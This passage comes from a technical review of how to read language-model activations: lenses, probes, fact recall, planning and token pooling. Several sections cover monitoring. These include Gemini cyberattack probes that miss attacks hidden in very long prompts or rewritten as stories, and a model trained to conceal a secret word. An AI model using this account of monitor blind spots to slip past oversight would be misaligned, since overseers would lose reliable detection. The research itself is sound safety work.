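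**Multilingual prompts.** Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues had already reported English-like intermediate predictions when they applied the logit lens to Llama 2 on prompts in other languages (*Do Llamas Work in English?*, 2024). The later work adds a causal test. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Claude answers with the Chinese word for "big", while its middle layers also show the English words "big" and "bigger". Replacing those English words with "long" and "longer" in the middle layers changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". This shows that the English-aligned representation contributes to the answer, but not that the model translates whole texts into English and back.

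Earlier layers can show correct predictions that later layers override. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave models worked examples with wrong labels, followed by a new case to classify. Predictions read from early layers were about as accurate as they were after correct examples, but beyond a certain depth, accuracy fell as the models followed the bad examples. Attention heads in late layers that copy the false labels seem to be part of the cause, since removing them reduced the effect. A more accurate early prediction doesn't mean that the model is hiding what it knows, since it learned to imitate the examples it is given.

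In *Towards Eliciting Latent Knowledge from LLMs with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give. Applying the logit lens to an intermediate layer helped to recover the word. Methods that used only the model's replies also worked, so the study doesn't show that inspecting a middle layer is necessary. The secret-word models of Torrielli and colleagues have the same basic design.

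### Where the middle begins and ends

Gurnee and colleagues find the Jacobian lens useful between about layers 38 and 92 of Sonnet 4.5. Below this range, the lens mostly returns noise. Within it, the same concept often stays at the top of the lens's list over several neighbouring tokens. Above it, the readings change from token to token and increasingly match the next word of the output.

These measurements all rely on the Jacobian lens, which may fail in early layers. To check the lower boundary without it, Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They measured whether the activation at that token was closer to the one for the first country or the second. In early layers, the activation moved gradually as they changed the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly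 to the other. Something seems to change at that depth, although the experiment covers only country names and doesn't rule out readable concepts in earlier layers.

Even within the range, the lens covers a small part of each activation. About 25 of its word vectors are active at a typical position, and together they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. But this part strongly influences what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into a part that the lens's words can express, which carried only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. When they swapped the first part for another concept's, that concept entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

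Lens readings can miss information that the model uses. When Claude continues a text with a fixed line width, it breaks lines in about the right place, so it must track how long each line is. Yet no numbers appear in the lens readings. Numbers do appear when someone asks Claude for the line's length, and changing them changes its answer. The same change doesn't affect where Claude breaks lines. A middle-layer reading without numbers would therefore be poor evidence that the model isn't counting.

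A word can be readable at a given depth in two tasks but affect the output in only one. While Claude continues a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appears in the readings, but swapping it for "French" doesn't stop the model from writing Spanish. If someone asks for a famous author in the passage's language, the same swap changes the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo.

### Attempts to reproduce the Jacobian lens

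Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's models, whose weights are not public. Anthropic released its code and invited outside comment. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, contains a commentary by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. His commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

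An attempt on GPT-2 gave the opposite result. The Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 barely changed the result for GPT-2 small.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that their lens was the worst of the three at matching the next token, so this result conflicts with the original work less than it seems to. The lens also did worse at predicting tokens one to five positions further on, which is more awkward because its formula averages over later positions. But neither measure tests whether the lens finds unspoken intermediate words, which is its main purpose. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so a new lens had less to correct.

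*The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, uses the original six prompt sets and found that the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on all of them. On typos, for example, the Jacobian lens scored 0.781 and the logit lens 0.432, where 1 would mean always ranking the right word first. Overall, the evidence favours the Jacobian lens for finding intermediate words in larger models. It is unclear how well it works in small ones, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the middle range changes with model size.

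### Why middle layers make better text embeddings

Separate evidence comes from text embeddings, which are vectors that software compares to find, group or classify texts. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer's output as an embedding on 32 English tasks from MTEB, a widely used benchmark. The tasks covered classification (ten), sentence similarity (nine), clustering (six), reranking (four) and deciding whether two texts match (three).

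In tests of several kinds of model, some intermediate layer beat the final one in nearly every task. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers that predict the next token, and BERT, which uses the text on both sides of a word and is trained to fill in gaps. They also included Mamba, which carries a running state forward instead of using attention, and the LLM2Vec models, which are versions of Llama 3 that can attend in both directions.

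Picking the best of many layers after seeing the scores produces some gain by luck, which may explain the smallest improvements. The average improvement of 16% over this many tasks is probably too large to be luck alone.

To explain the pattern, Skean and colleagues compared layers on seven measures of quality. Several build on an entropy that shows how widely a set of vectors spreads. Let Z be a matrix with one row per token, and let pᵢ be the i-th eigenvalue of ZZᵀ divided by the sum of all its eigenvalues. Then:

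entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If two tokens have identical vectors, one share is 1 and the entropy is 0. If their vectors are perpendicular and equally long, both shares are ½ and the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69.

Prompt entropy applies this formula to the tokens of one text, and dataset entropy applies it to the average vectors of many texts. Effective rank estimates how many dimensions the vectors use. Curvature is the average angle by which the path through successive token vectors turns. The other three measures (InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME) test whether two copies of a text, both garbled with typos and split words, still get similar vectors.

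In Pythia, prompt entropy dips sharply in the middle layers, and the dip is deeper in larger versions. Skean and colleagues interpret this as compression, in which the middle layers discard noise but keep the meaning. They link it to next-token training, partly because of a comparison with image models. In four image models trained in other ways, performance kept improving towards the last layer, while AIM, which predicts image patches in order, had the same entropy dip as Pythia and performed best in its middle layers.

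Compression can't be the whole explanation. AIM is only one model, and BERT and Mamba also did better at intermediate layers even though BERT's entropy stays high throughout and Mamba's is fairly flat. The measures correlate strongly with task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M, but any two quantities that change smoothly with depth are likely to correlate.

A simpler explanation, which Skean and colleagues also mention, is that the last layer becomes too specialised in the training task. For example, two complaints about a late parcel may mean nearly the same thing, but if one stops after "the" and the other ends with a full stop, very different words will follow, so their final vectors have to differ. The final layer therefore performs worse on the 22 tasks that compare whole vectors. It may still encode the topic, though, because a trained probe can ignore the directions that encode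 the next word. In the image questions described earlier, probes could read an object's colour about as well from the final scores as from the best layer.

*Layer by Layer* gives good reason to try middle layers when comparing texts. It provides little evidence about reasoning, because none of its tasks tests whether a layer contains a reasoning step that the model doesn't write out, or whether the model uses that step.

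### Why the best depth varies

A property can't be read as the result of a computation until the model has done that computation, and later layers may then obscure it with information needed to predict the next word. The best layer therefore depends on how many steps the model takes to compute the property and what it does with it afterwards. It can also depend on how the model uses a concept within one task. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude needs a concept's vectors in earlier layers to avoid mentioning the concept, but needs those in later layers to name it.

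In the clearest example, Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49 to the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires first computing 21 and then 42. At the prompt's last token, 21 reaches the top of the Jacobian lens's ranking at around layer 71. The number 42 follows at around layer 79, and 49 takes over only in the final layers, so no single layer is best for finding all three numbers.

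## What is computed at earlier tokens, and how does it reach the last one?

Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the model predicts "Apple". The last token, "by", has nothing to do with any company on its own, so whatever its vector contains about Beats Music must have come from earlier tokens through attention. The model may already have done much of the computation at those tokens, and someone who reads only the last token's vector may see the result but miss the intermediate steps.

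### Recalling a single fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall a fact like this one:

1. At "Music", the last token of the company's name, the feed-forward parts of early layers add information associated with the company.
2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token.
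3. In later layers, attention at the last token uses the relation to extract "Apple" from the vector at "Music".

The last token of a name matters because no earlier position can depend on the whole name.

Part of the evidence for this account comes from an earlier experiment by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

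- The clean run predicts "Seattle", and the researchers store every activation.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), which makes "Seattle" less likely.
- In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one stored activation at one site, then let the model compute the rest from there.

They then compare the probability of the right answer across the runs:

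total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of a site = P(restored at that site) − P(corrupted)

If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.7 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.4 after restoring one activation, the total effect is 0.6 and that site's indirect effect is 0.3.

Over 1,000 factual statements, the total effect in GPT-2 XL averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token at layer 15 (of 48) recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. This strong effect at the subject was the new finding, and feed-forward outputs accounted for most of it, with a peak of 6.6 points compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring late layers at the prompt's last token also had a large effect, as expected, because restoring the final layer there always recovers the total effect. Attention mattered more than feed-forward outputs at that token.

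Indirect effects at different sites don't add up to the total effect, because neighbouring layers at one token contain mostly the same information. Causal tracing shows only that a clean vector at some site is enough to restore the answer, not when the information moves from that site to the last token.

Geva and colleagues measured how information reaches the last token by blocking its attention to earlier tokens. For a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), they set the last token's attention scores for chosen earlier tokens to minus infinity, so that the softmax gave those tokens a weight of zero. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens in earlier layers cut it by 35–45%. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the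 subject, and this held for prompts that put the two in a different order.

To see what the subject's vector contains by then, they applied the logit lens to it and counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the subject's last token, the share of matching tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at the last token of the prompt. With the subject's embeddings alone, even the best token in each name averaged only 19% in GPT-2 and 29% in GPT-J, so the model must add much of this information as it processes the name.

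For "Joe Montana", GPT-J's list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". A prompt about his sport needs only one of these associations, so reading the vector at the last token would probably miss the others. The lists also contain mistakes. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so it is safer to say the vector holds associations than facts.

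The two studies disagree somewhat about which components matter. Meng and colleagues emphasise feed-forward parts in the middle layers, while Geva and colleagues emphasise those in lower layers and the attention heads that extract the answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early feed-forward parts play a key role in GPT-style models, whereas models based on Qwen rely more on attention. The layer where GPT-2 recalls a fact is therefore a poor guide to where a newer model recalls it.

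### Recall at the name or at the last token

A more basic limitation of patching is that it replaces a whole vector, including everything earlier layers put there. If the answer changes, it is hard to tell whether the site computed something new or only passed on what it received.

Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, avoid this by swapping weights instead of activations, a method they call dynamic weight grafting. They take a model and a copy of it fine-tuned on new facts. They then run text through the model, using the fine-tuned weights at some token positions and the original weights at the rest. Later tokens attend to what these mixed weights produced. If the model recalls a new fact, the positions with fine-tuned weights were enough to retrieve it.

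The new facts were invented film castings, for example that Sarah Alexander starred in a film with Annette O'Toole. Nief and colleagues made 1,000 of them, wrote each one in several ways, and fine-tuned four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on them. They tested prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and counted an answer as correct if the co-star's name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

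| Positions that use the fine-tuned weights | Recall of the new facts (top five) |
|---|---|
| All | 100% in Gemma |
| First actor's name and last token | all or nearly all of the fine-tuned model's score, in all four models |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma |
| First actor's name only | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| All except those two | near zero |

The first actor's name and the last token are therefore the two places that matter, and in some cases one of them is enough. Nief and colleagues call the process at the name "enrichment" and the one at the last token "recall". Enrichment matches the account by Geva and colleagues, but recall does not, because the model can retrieve a co-star at the last token even when the weights that processed the actor's name were never trained on the film. This worked much better in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

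In Gemma and Llama 3, most of the recall came from the feed-forward parts in the last quarter of the layers, together with the matrix that writes the attention result back into the residual stream. Leaving that matrix out reduced top-five accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3.

A stricter test used a third model, fine-tuned on the same kind of sentence about other actors. This model supplied the attention weights at both places, and the model that had learned the facts supplied only the writing matrix and feed-forward parts at the last token. Gemma still reached 63% and Llama 3 34%. For these facts, the co-star may first become readable in late layers at the last token, in which case someone who looked only at the actor's name would miss it.

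The top-five measure is generous. In one of Gemma's last-token results, the model gave "John" a probability of 90% and the correct "Uta" 0.8%, which counted as a success because "Uta" ranked fifth. Both single pathways were weaker under stricter measures and after gentler fine-tuning. The experiment also tested facts that small models learned in fine-tuning, and facts from the original training may work differently. The result for the two positions together is more secure because it held in all four models and for both real and invented actors.

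### Two-step questions

A two-step question has an intermediate answer that appears in neither the prompt nor the reply. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) looked for these two names in the activations at "Imagine" and at the last token, "is".

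They built 82,020 such questions and removed those that a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, they dropped a question if the model answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is". They also checked that the model could answer the first step when asked it separately.

The researchers used Patchscopes to read the activations. In this method, the model acts as its own verbalizer without extra training. The reading prompt lists some names with short descriptions ("Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation") and ends with a placeholder, "x". The researchers replace the vector at "x" with the one they want to read and let the model continue. If the model writes about John Lennon, they count him as readable at the layer and token position the vector came from.

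The table below gives results for questions the models answered correctly. Each cell shows how often the name was readable and the average layer at which it first became readable.

| Model (layers) | Lennon at "Imagine" | Lennon at "is" | Ono at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
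| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |

The intermediate name, Lennon, becomes readable at "Imagine" several layers before it does at the last token, "is". To test whether the last token depends on this information, Biran and colleagues blocked attention from "is" to "Imagine" over windows of seven layers. They detected a transfer, by this test or by finding Lennon at the last token, in 78–97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

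In the three Llama models in the table, Ono becomes readable at the last token slightly earlier, on average, than Lennon. The averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't establish the order within any one question. But attention may sometimes extract Ono directly from the vector at "Imagine", in which case Lennon's name would never have to appear at the last token.

The percentages depend heavily on the reading method. Biran and colleagues tried every layer of the reading prompt, sampled three continuations each time, and counted a single hit as a success. After they insert the vector, it passes through more blocks, which may recall the singer from a vector that so far represents only the song, so the early layer numbers may be too low. The method can also miss names that are present. It found Ono in only 71–86% of the questions that the model went on to answer correctly.

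Reading only the last token would lose the most information when the model gets the answer wrong. Biran and colleagues also tested questions that a model failed even though it could answer each step separately. In 41–78% of these, the answer to the first step (the equivalent of Lennon) was still readable at the last token of that step. A wrong name at the final token doesn't show which step failed, but a reading at "Imagine" can help identify it.

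They attribute many of these failures to the model resolving the first step too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second. To test this, they took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer of the same token, and let the model continue, in effect giving it more layers. Some choice of layers produced the right answer for 32–66% of the failed questions. This supports the explanation, but a 32-layer model has about 500 pairs of layers to try, so some of the successes are probably luck.

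None of these readings shows that the model uses the intermediate name itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward parts using components called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

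### Planning at the end of a line

The same study includes a case where the useful information is about a word the model hasn't written yet. In Anthropic's example, a couplet's first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude's second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues found that the model represents possible rhymes before it writes the second line, rather than only when it reaches the end. Features for rhymes including "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written "His".

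This alone would be weak evidence of planning. The first line ends in "grab it", which already limits the possible rhymes. A method might detect "rabbit" at the line break because the vector represents the sound, even if the model never used the word to write the next line. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suppressed the features for the planned rhyme at the line break and added features for a different word, which changed how the line ended. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. This is good evidence that the model stores a candidate ending at the line break and uses it later.

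*What's the plan?* (2026), which studies rhymes and question answering, divides planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of the word it is aiming for. In backward planning, that representation influences the words that lead up to it. A changed final word is direct evidence for forward planning, but evidence for backward planning has to come from the middle of the line, for example if "starving" is replaced by a word that suits the new ending.

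When Claude starts the second line, the last token is the line break. This is the right token to read, but its final layer only has to support the prediction of "His", and later tokens don't attend to that layer. Once the model reaches "starving", the final layer at the last token does point to "rabbit", but only because that is now the next word. To see the plan in advance, one has to read an intermediate layer at the line break.

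### Information about future tokens

Rhymes are a special case because the poem's form requires a particular kind of ending. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked how much a single activation reveals about upcoming tokens in general. In the Colosseum prompt, the model uses the vector at "city" to predict "of", and the question is whether that vector also reveals "Rome". The researchers tested this in GPT-J by fitting linear maps to activations and by transplanting activations into other runs. At some layers, they could match the model's later predictions from a single activation with more than 48% accuracy.

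Information computed at an earlier token can help predict a later one even if the model did not plan ahead. Representing that the text is about a famous building and its location helps the model predict "of" after "The Colosseum is in the city". The same information also makes "Rome" likely two tokens later.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu et al., 2024) names the two possibilities. In pre-caching, the model computes something at an earlier token because it will help with later ones, even if it doesn't help with the next one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help with later ones too.

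To separate them, Wu and colleagues used myopic training, in which errors on later tokens can't change how the model computes earlier activations. This training doesn't reward pre-caching, so if the resulting model predicts text almost as well as a normal one, pre-caching contributes little. They first built an artificial task that a model can solve only by pre-caching. In ordinary text, they found little pre-caching in GPT-2, but it mattered more as model size increased and was not negligible in larger models.

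*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines the same question in Gemma 2. It fits linear maps that predict tokens up to five positions ahead, much as *Future Lens* does, and checks which features these maps rely on. If pre-caching explained their success, they should rely most on features that training shaped for later tokens. The correlation was negative at every distance, so the maps relied more on features that help directly with the next token. The paper calls this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

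This is compatible with the rhyme result. The correlations describe ordinary text and short distances, while "rabbit" comes at least seven tokens after the line break in a text that has to rhyme. A model could plan in the few places where planning helps and still leave mostly breadcrumbs elsewhere. Being able to predict a future word from activations is therefore weak evidence that the model has planned it. The rhyme experiment is stronger evidence because it involved changing the stored word and observing the effect.

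Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, try to avoid the problems of probes altogether. A probe learns from its training data, so its accuracy reflects its own capacity as well as the activation's contents. They instead train a network to compress a whole group of activations into one of a fixed number of codes. They then measure the mutual information between the code A for the activations before the output and the code B for activations at later tokens:

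I(A; B) = Σ p(a,b) · log [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. The result is zero if the two codes are independent, and log 2 if each takes two equally likely values and they always match.

When a task required looking far ahead, the activations before the output shared information with tokens well beyond the next one, whereas when local syntax was enough, the shared information was concentrated near the next token. The activations also retained some information about correct continuations that the model didn't choose. Training a model to predict several tokens at once only modestly reduced the concentration of information near the next token.

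These results don't settle whether the model stores information deliberately. Two codes can share information because both reflect the same prompt, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis would predict. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning and use it only for comparisons within one experiment. The codes also discard detail, and the method averages over many texts, so it can't show what the model has stored at one token of one prompt. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also warn about probes, because scores based on them didn't reliably follow the true mutual information in simple controlled tests. Comparing probe accuracy at different distances may therefore give a misleading picture of how far ahead a model looks.

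### Neighbouring tokens at the end of a prompt

The relevant earlier token may be only a few positions before the last one. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) uses harmful and harmless instructions to compare two of the positions called the "last token" in a chat prompt, the end of the user's instruction and the end of the template.

At the last token of the instruction, activations cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while at the end of the template they cluster by whether the model refuses. For example, if a model wrongly refuses a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer process, its activation should fall with those for harmless instructions at the first position and with those for refused instructions at the second.

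A researcher who tries to detect harmful requests by reading activations only at the end of the template could therefore build a detector of refusals instead. The two detectors would give similar results on most data, because models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. They would differ only on requests that the model wrongly refuses or wrongly answers.

The clusters show which property most clearly separates the activations at each position, but the other property may still be present. Tokens at the end of the template can attend to the whole instruction, so a trained probe might well find harmfulness there too.

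## When does a single token miss a property of the whole text?

The last token's activation can depend on the whole text, but attention may not have copied a given property there, especially if the property doesn't help predict upcoming tokens. If a customer types a card number on the second page of a ten-page transcript, a probe on the last token may not detect it. A probe may have to read many tokens and pool the results to do so.

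### Four ways to get one score

Suppose a linear probe gives token t the score s_t = w · h(l,t) + b, where w and b come from training. For a text of T tokens, these are the usual options:

| Pooling | Score for the text |
|---|---|
| Last token | s_T |
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T |
| Maximum | the highest of s₁, s₂, …, s_T |
| Attention | α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + α_T s_T, with α_t = exp(q · h(l,t)) / Σⱼ exp(q · h(l,j)) |

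In attention pooling, training also sets the vector q, which determines how much each token counts. The weights α_t are positive and add up to 1. If q is zero, the weights are equal and the result is the mean of the token scores. If one token's value of q · h(l,t) is much larger than the others, the result is close to that token's score.

With a linear probe, averaging the tokens' scores gives the same result as scoring their average activation. This equivalence doesn't hold for the maximum. Some researchers take the highest value of each vector entry across the tokens, but this combines entries from different tokens into a vector that the model may never have computed.

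The last token suits a decision the model is about to make, such as whether to refuse, because whatever determines the next word has to reach that position. A steady trait that affects every token slightly, such as a formal tone, is easier to detect in the mean over tokens. Suppose token scores for the trait have a standard deviation of 1 and the trait raises each score by 0.2. That shift is barely noticeable at one token, but the mean of 1,000 independent scores has a standard error of 1/√1,000, or about 0.032, so the shift is more than six standard errors.

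The maximum score across tokens is better than the mean for detecting a brief event. Suppose 1,000 token scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one of them rises from 0 to 8. The mean rises by 8/1,000 = 0.008, about a quarter of its standard error, which is too small to distinguish from noise. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is usually near 3.2, so a maximum of 8 stands out. The last token's score may not change at all if the event is far from the end.

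The maximum does worse on the steady trait. Raising every score by 0.2 moves the maximum from about 3.2 to 3.4, a smaller change than its variation of about 0.35 between texts.

### False alarms in longer texts

The longer a text is, the more likely it is that some ordinary token will score highly. Suppose the probe raises an alarm whenever any token scores above 4, which an ordinary token does about 3 times in 100,000. A harmless text of 1,000 tokens then causes a false alarm about 3% of the time. The rate is 27% for 10,000 tokens and 96% for 100,000.

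For a text of a million tokens, the threshold would have to rise to about 5.4 to return the rate to 3%. An event that scores 8 would still exceed it, but one that scores 5 would not. These figures assume independent, normally distributed scores. Real scores at neighbouring tokens tend to be similar, which leaves fewer separate chances to exceed the threshold, but they may also include more extreme values than a normal distribution.

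Kramár, Engels and colleagues ran into this problem at Google DeepMind and describe it in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks from activations at a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and also used short prompts to set the alarm thresholds. They then tested the probes on very long prompts, made by surrounding a request with code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

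| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum (MultiMax), with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |

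MultiMax gives each token several learned scores, one per "head", takes the highest value of each across the text, and adds them up.

The mean and attention probes missed only 14% and 10% of short attacks, so they seem to fail on long ones because of the length. The formula for attention pooling shows how this can happen. Suppose q · h(l,t) is 6.9 higher at the harmful token than at each of the others. Among 1,000 tokens, the harmful token then gets about half of the total weight, since exp(6.9) is close to 1,000. Among a million tokens, it gets 0.1%, and the rest of the text dominates the pooled result.

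Among the probes trained on short prompts, the best compromise uses the highest average score over any ten neighbouring tokens. One stray token has less effect on this average, while a harmful phrase can raise all ten scores. With equal weights, ten tokens that each score 3 give an average of 3, more than nine times its standard error. An attention probe whose training included long prompts did about as well, but cost 22 times as much to train.

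No design did best on every test. The window probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, not much better than the mean probe's 48%. Kramár and colleagues found that attention pooling did slightly better than taking the maximum on twelve public datasets where the training and test texts came from the same source. Taking the maximum therefore seems to help mainly when signals are rare and texts are long. Their main comparison of pooling methods includes no last-token probe, so it doesn't show how much any of them improves on using a single token.

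### Last-token probes and whole-sequence classifiers

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, set up a controlled version of the card-number problem. They took long documents, inserted a passage with personal data into about half of them, and cut each one to 2,048 tokens. They trained three probes on Qwen3.5-9B's activations for 1,000 documents and tested them on 100 others. A probe that read one vector per document reached 72% accuracy. MultiMax and their own new method both reached 100%.

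A gap of 28 points on 100 test documents is too large to be luck, but its cause is less clear. Zhang and colleagues call the weaker probe a last-token probe, yet they describe its input as the mean of the final-layer activations. If that description is right, the experiment shows that averaging dilutes the signal from a short passage, as in the numerical example, and gives no direct evidence about the last token. MultiMax also read layer 16 instead of the final layer, which may explain part of its advantage.

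Their other four tasks do use the final-layer activation at the last token. The table shows the accuracies for Qwen3.5-9B.

| What the probe has to detect | Last token | MultiMax | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's request contradicts the system prompt | 80.2% | 92.9% | 90.1% |
| Written reasoning explores several hypotheses | 76.5% | 87.0% | 84.5% |
| A prompt is unsafe | 74.1% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
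| Written reasoning goes round in circles | 89.5% | 87.5% | 91.5% |

The largest gaps are on the first two tasks. To find a contradiction, a probe may have to compare an instruction in the system prompt with a detail in the user's message, and the model may not have stored the result of that comparison at the last token. The gap is smaller for unsafe prompts, most of which are shorter than 50 tokens.

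For circular reasoning, the last token did about as well as the alternatives. The differences were two points, which is within the margin of error for 200 test examples. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the last token usually already encodes the repetition, even though detecting it requires a long stretch of text. The length of a text is therefore not enough reason to rule out the last token, since the model may already have summarised the property there.

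Their remedy, speculative probing, reuses a part that some recent models already have. To generate text faster, these models come with a small extra transformer layer that drafts upcoming tokens for the main model to check. At each position, this layer combines the main model's final-layer activation with the embedding of the following token. The method works as follows:

1. At the end of the text, a learned vector replaces the embedding of the following token.
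2. The extra layer attends from this position to all the earlier ones, using results that it has already stored while drafting.
3. A linear classifier reads the output.

Training adjusts only the learned vector and the classifier, about 8,200 parameters in the personal data test, compared with 412,000 for MultiMax. The method still reads one vector at the end of the text, but training makes that position collect information for classification instead of for predicting the next token. This makes the result harder to interpret than an ordinary probe's, because a correct answer shows only that the sequence contains the information, not that the main model had gathered it at the last token.

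Speculative probing matched or beat MultiMax in 8 of 16 combinations of model and task. It also generalized better to an outside set of unsafe prompts, where a version with two learned vectors scored 79%. MultiMax and the last-token probe both scored 69% on that set, down from 80.5% and 74.1% on the original one.

The method depends on a good drafting layer. MiniCPM4.1-8B's drafting layer was trained separately after the main model was finished, and with it the method did worse than the last-token probe at recognising reasoning with several hypotheses.

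### Errors show up most clearly at the answer

If a property concerns a few identifiable tokens, a researcher can read the activations at those tokens directly instead of pooling. Orgad and colleagues did this with probes that detect wrong answers. They used the "exact answer tokens", which are the tokens that would have to change to make a correct answer wrong or a wrong one correct, ignoring anything the model writes afterwards. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…", these are the tokens of "Hartford".

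The table compares the AUC of probes at the last generated token and the last exact answer token. Winobias tests whether a model uses gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to.

| Model and questions | Last generated token | Last exact answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct, TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, maths | 0.74 | 0.92 |
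| Llama3-8b-instruct, TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, Winobias | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, maths | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The answer token scored highest every time, though on TriviaQA with Llama 3 the last generated token came within 0.02 of it. The signal is also strong right after the prompt, probably because the model's activations there reflect how well it can answer questions of that kind. It weakens as the reply begins, peaks at the exact answer, then drops and partly recovers towards the end. A probe at the last token therefore still detects the signal, but it is weaker there than at the answer a few words earlier.

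The answer token is harder to read in practice because its position differs from reply to reply. Orgad and colleagues used a language model to find it, which adds a step to a method that is appealing because it takes almost no compute. Even at this better position, a probe trained on one task worked on another only if both needed similar skills, such as recalling facts.

### Meaning spread over a generated text

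A general property, such as a text's overall meaning, may have no single best token to read it from. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave Qwen3-14B captions of pictures, but not the pictures themselves, and asked it to imagine what each scene would look like. They recorded the final-layer activations for the 128 tokens it generated. They then used a separate vision model to turn each picture into a vector, and checked whether captions of similar-looking pictures also had similar vectors in the language model.

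Their measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let K_ij be the dot product of the language model's vectors for captions i and j, and L_ij the dot product of the vision model's vectors for the two pictures. After centring both sets of numbers, the alignment is:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

Much like a correlation, this measure is 1 if the two sets of similarities agree perfectly and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The ordinary version can give high values for unrelated vectors that have many entries compared with the number of examples, so Wang and colleagues used a version that corrects for this.

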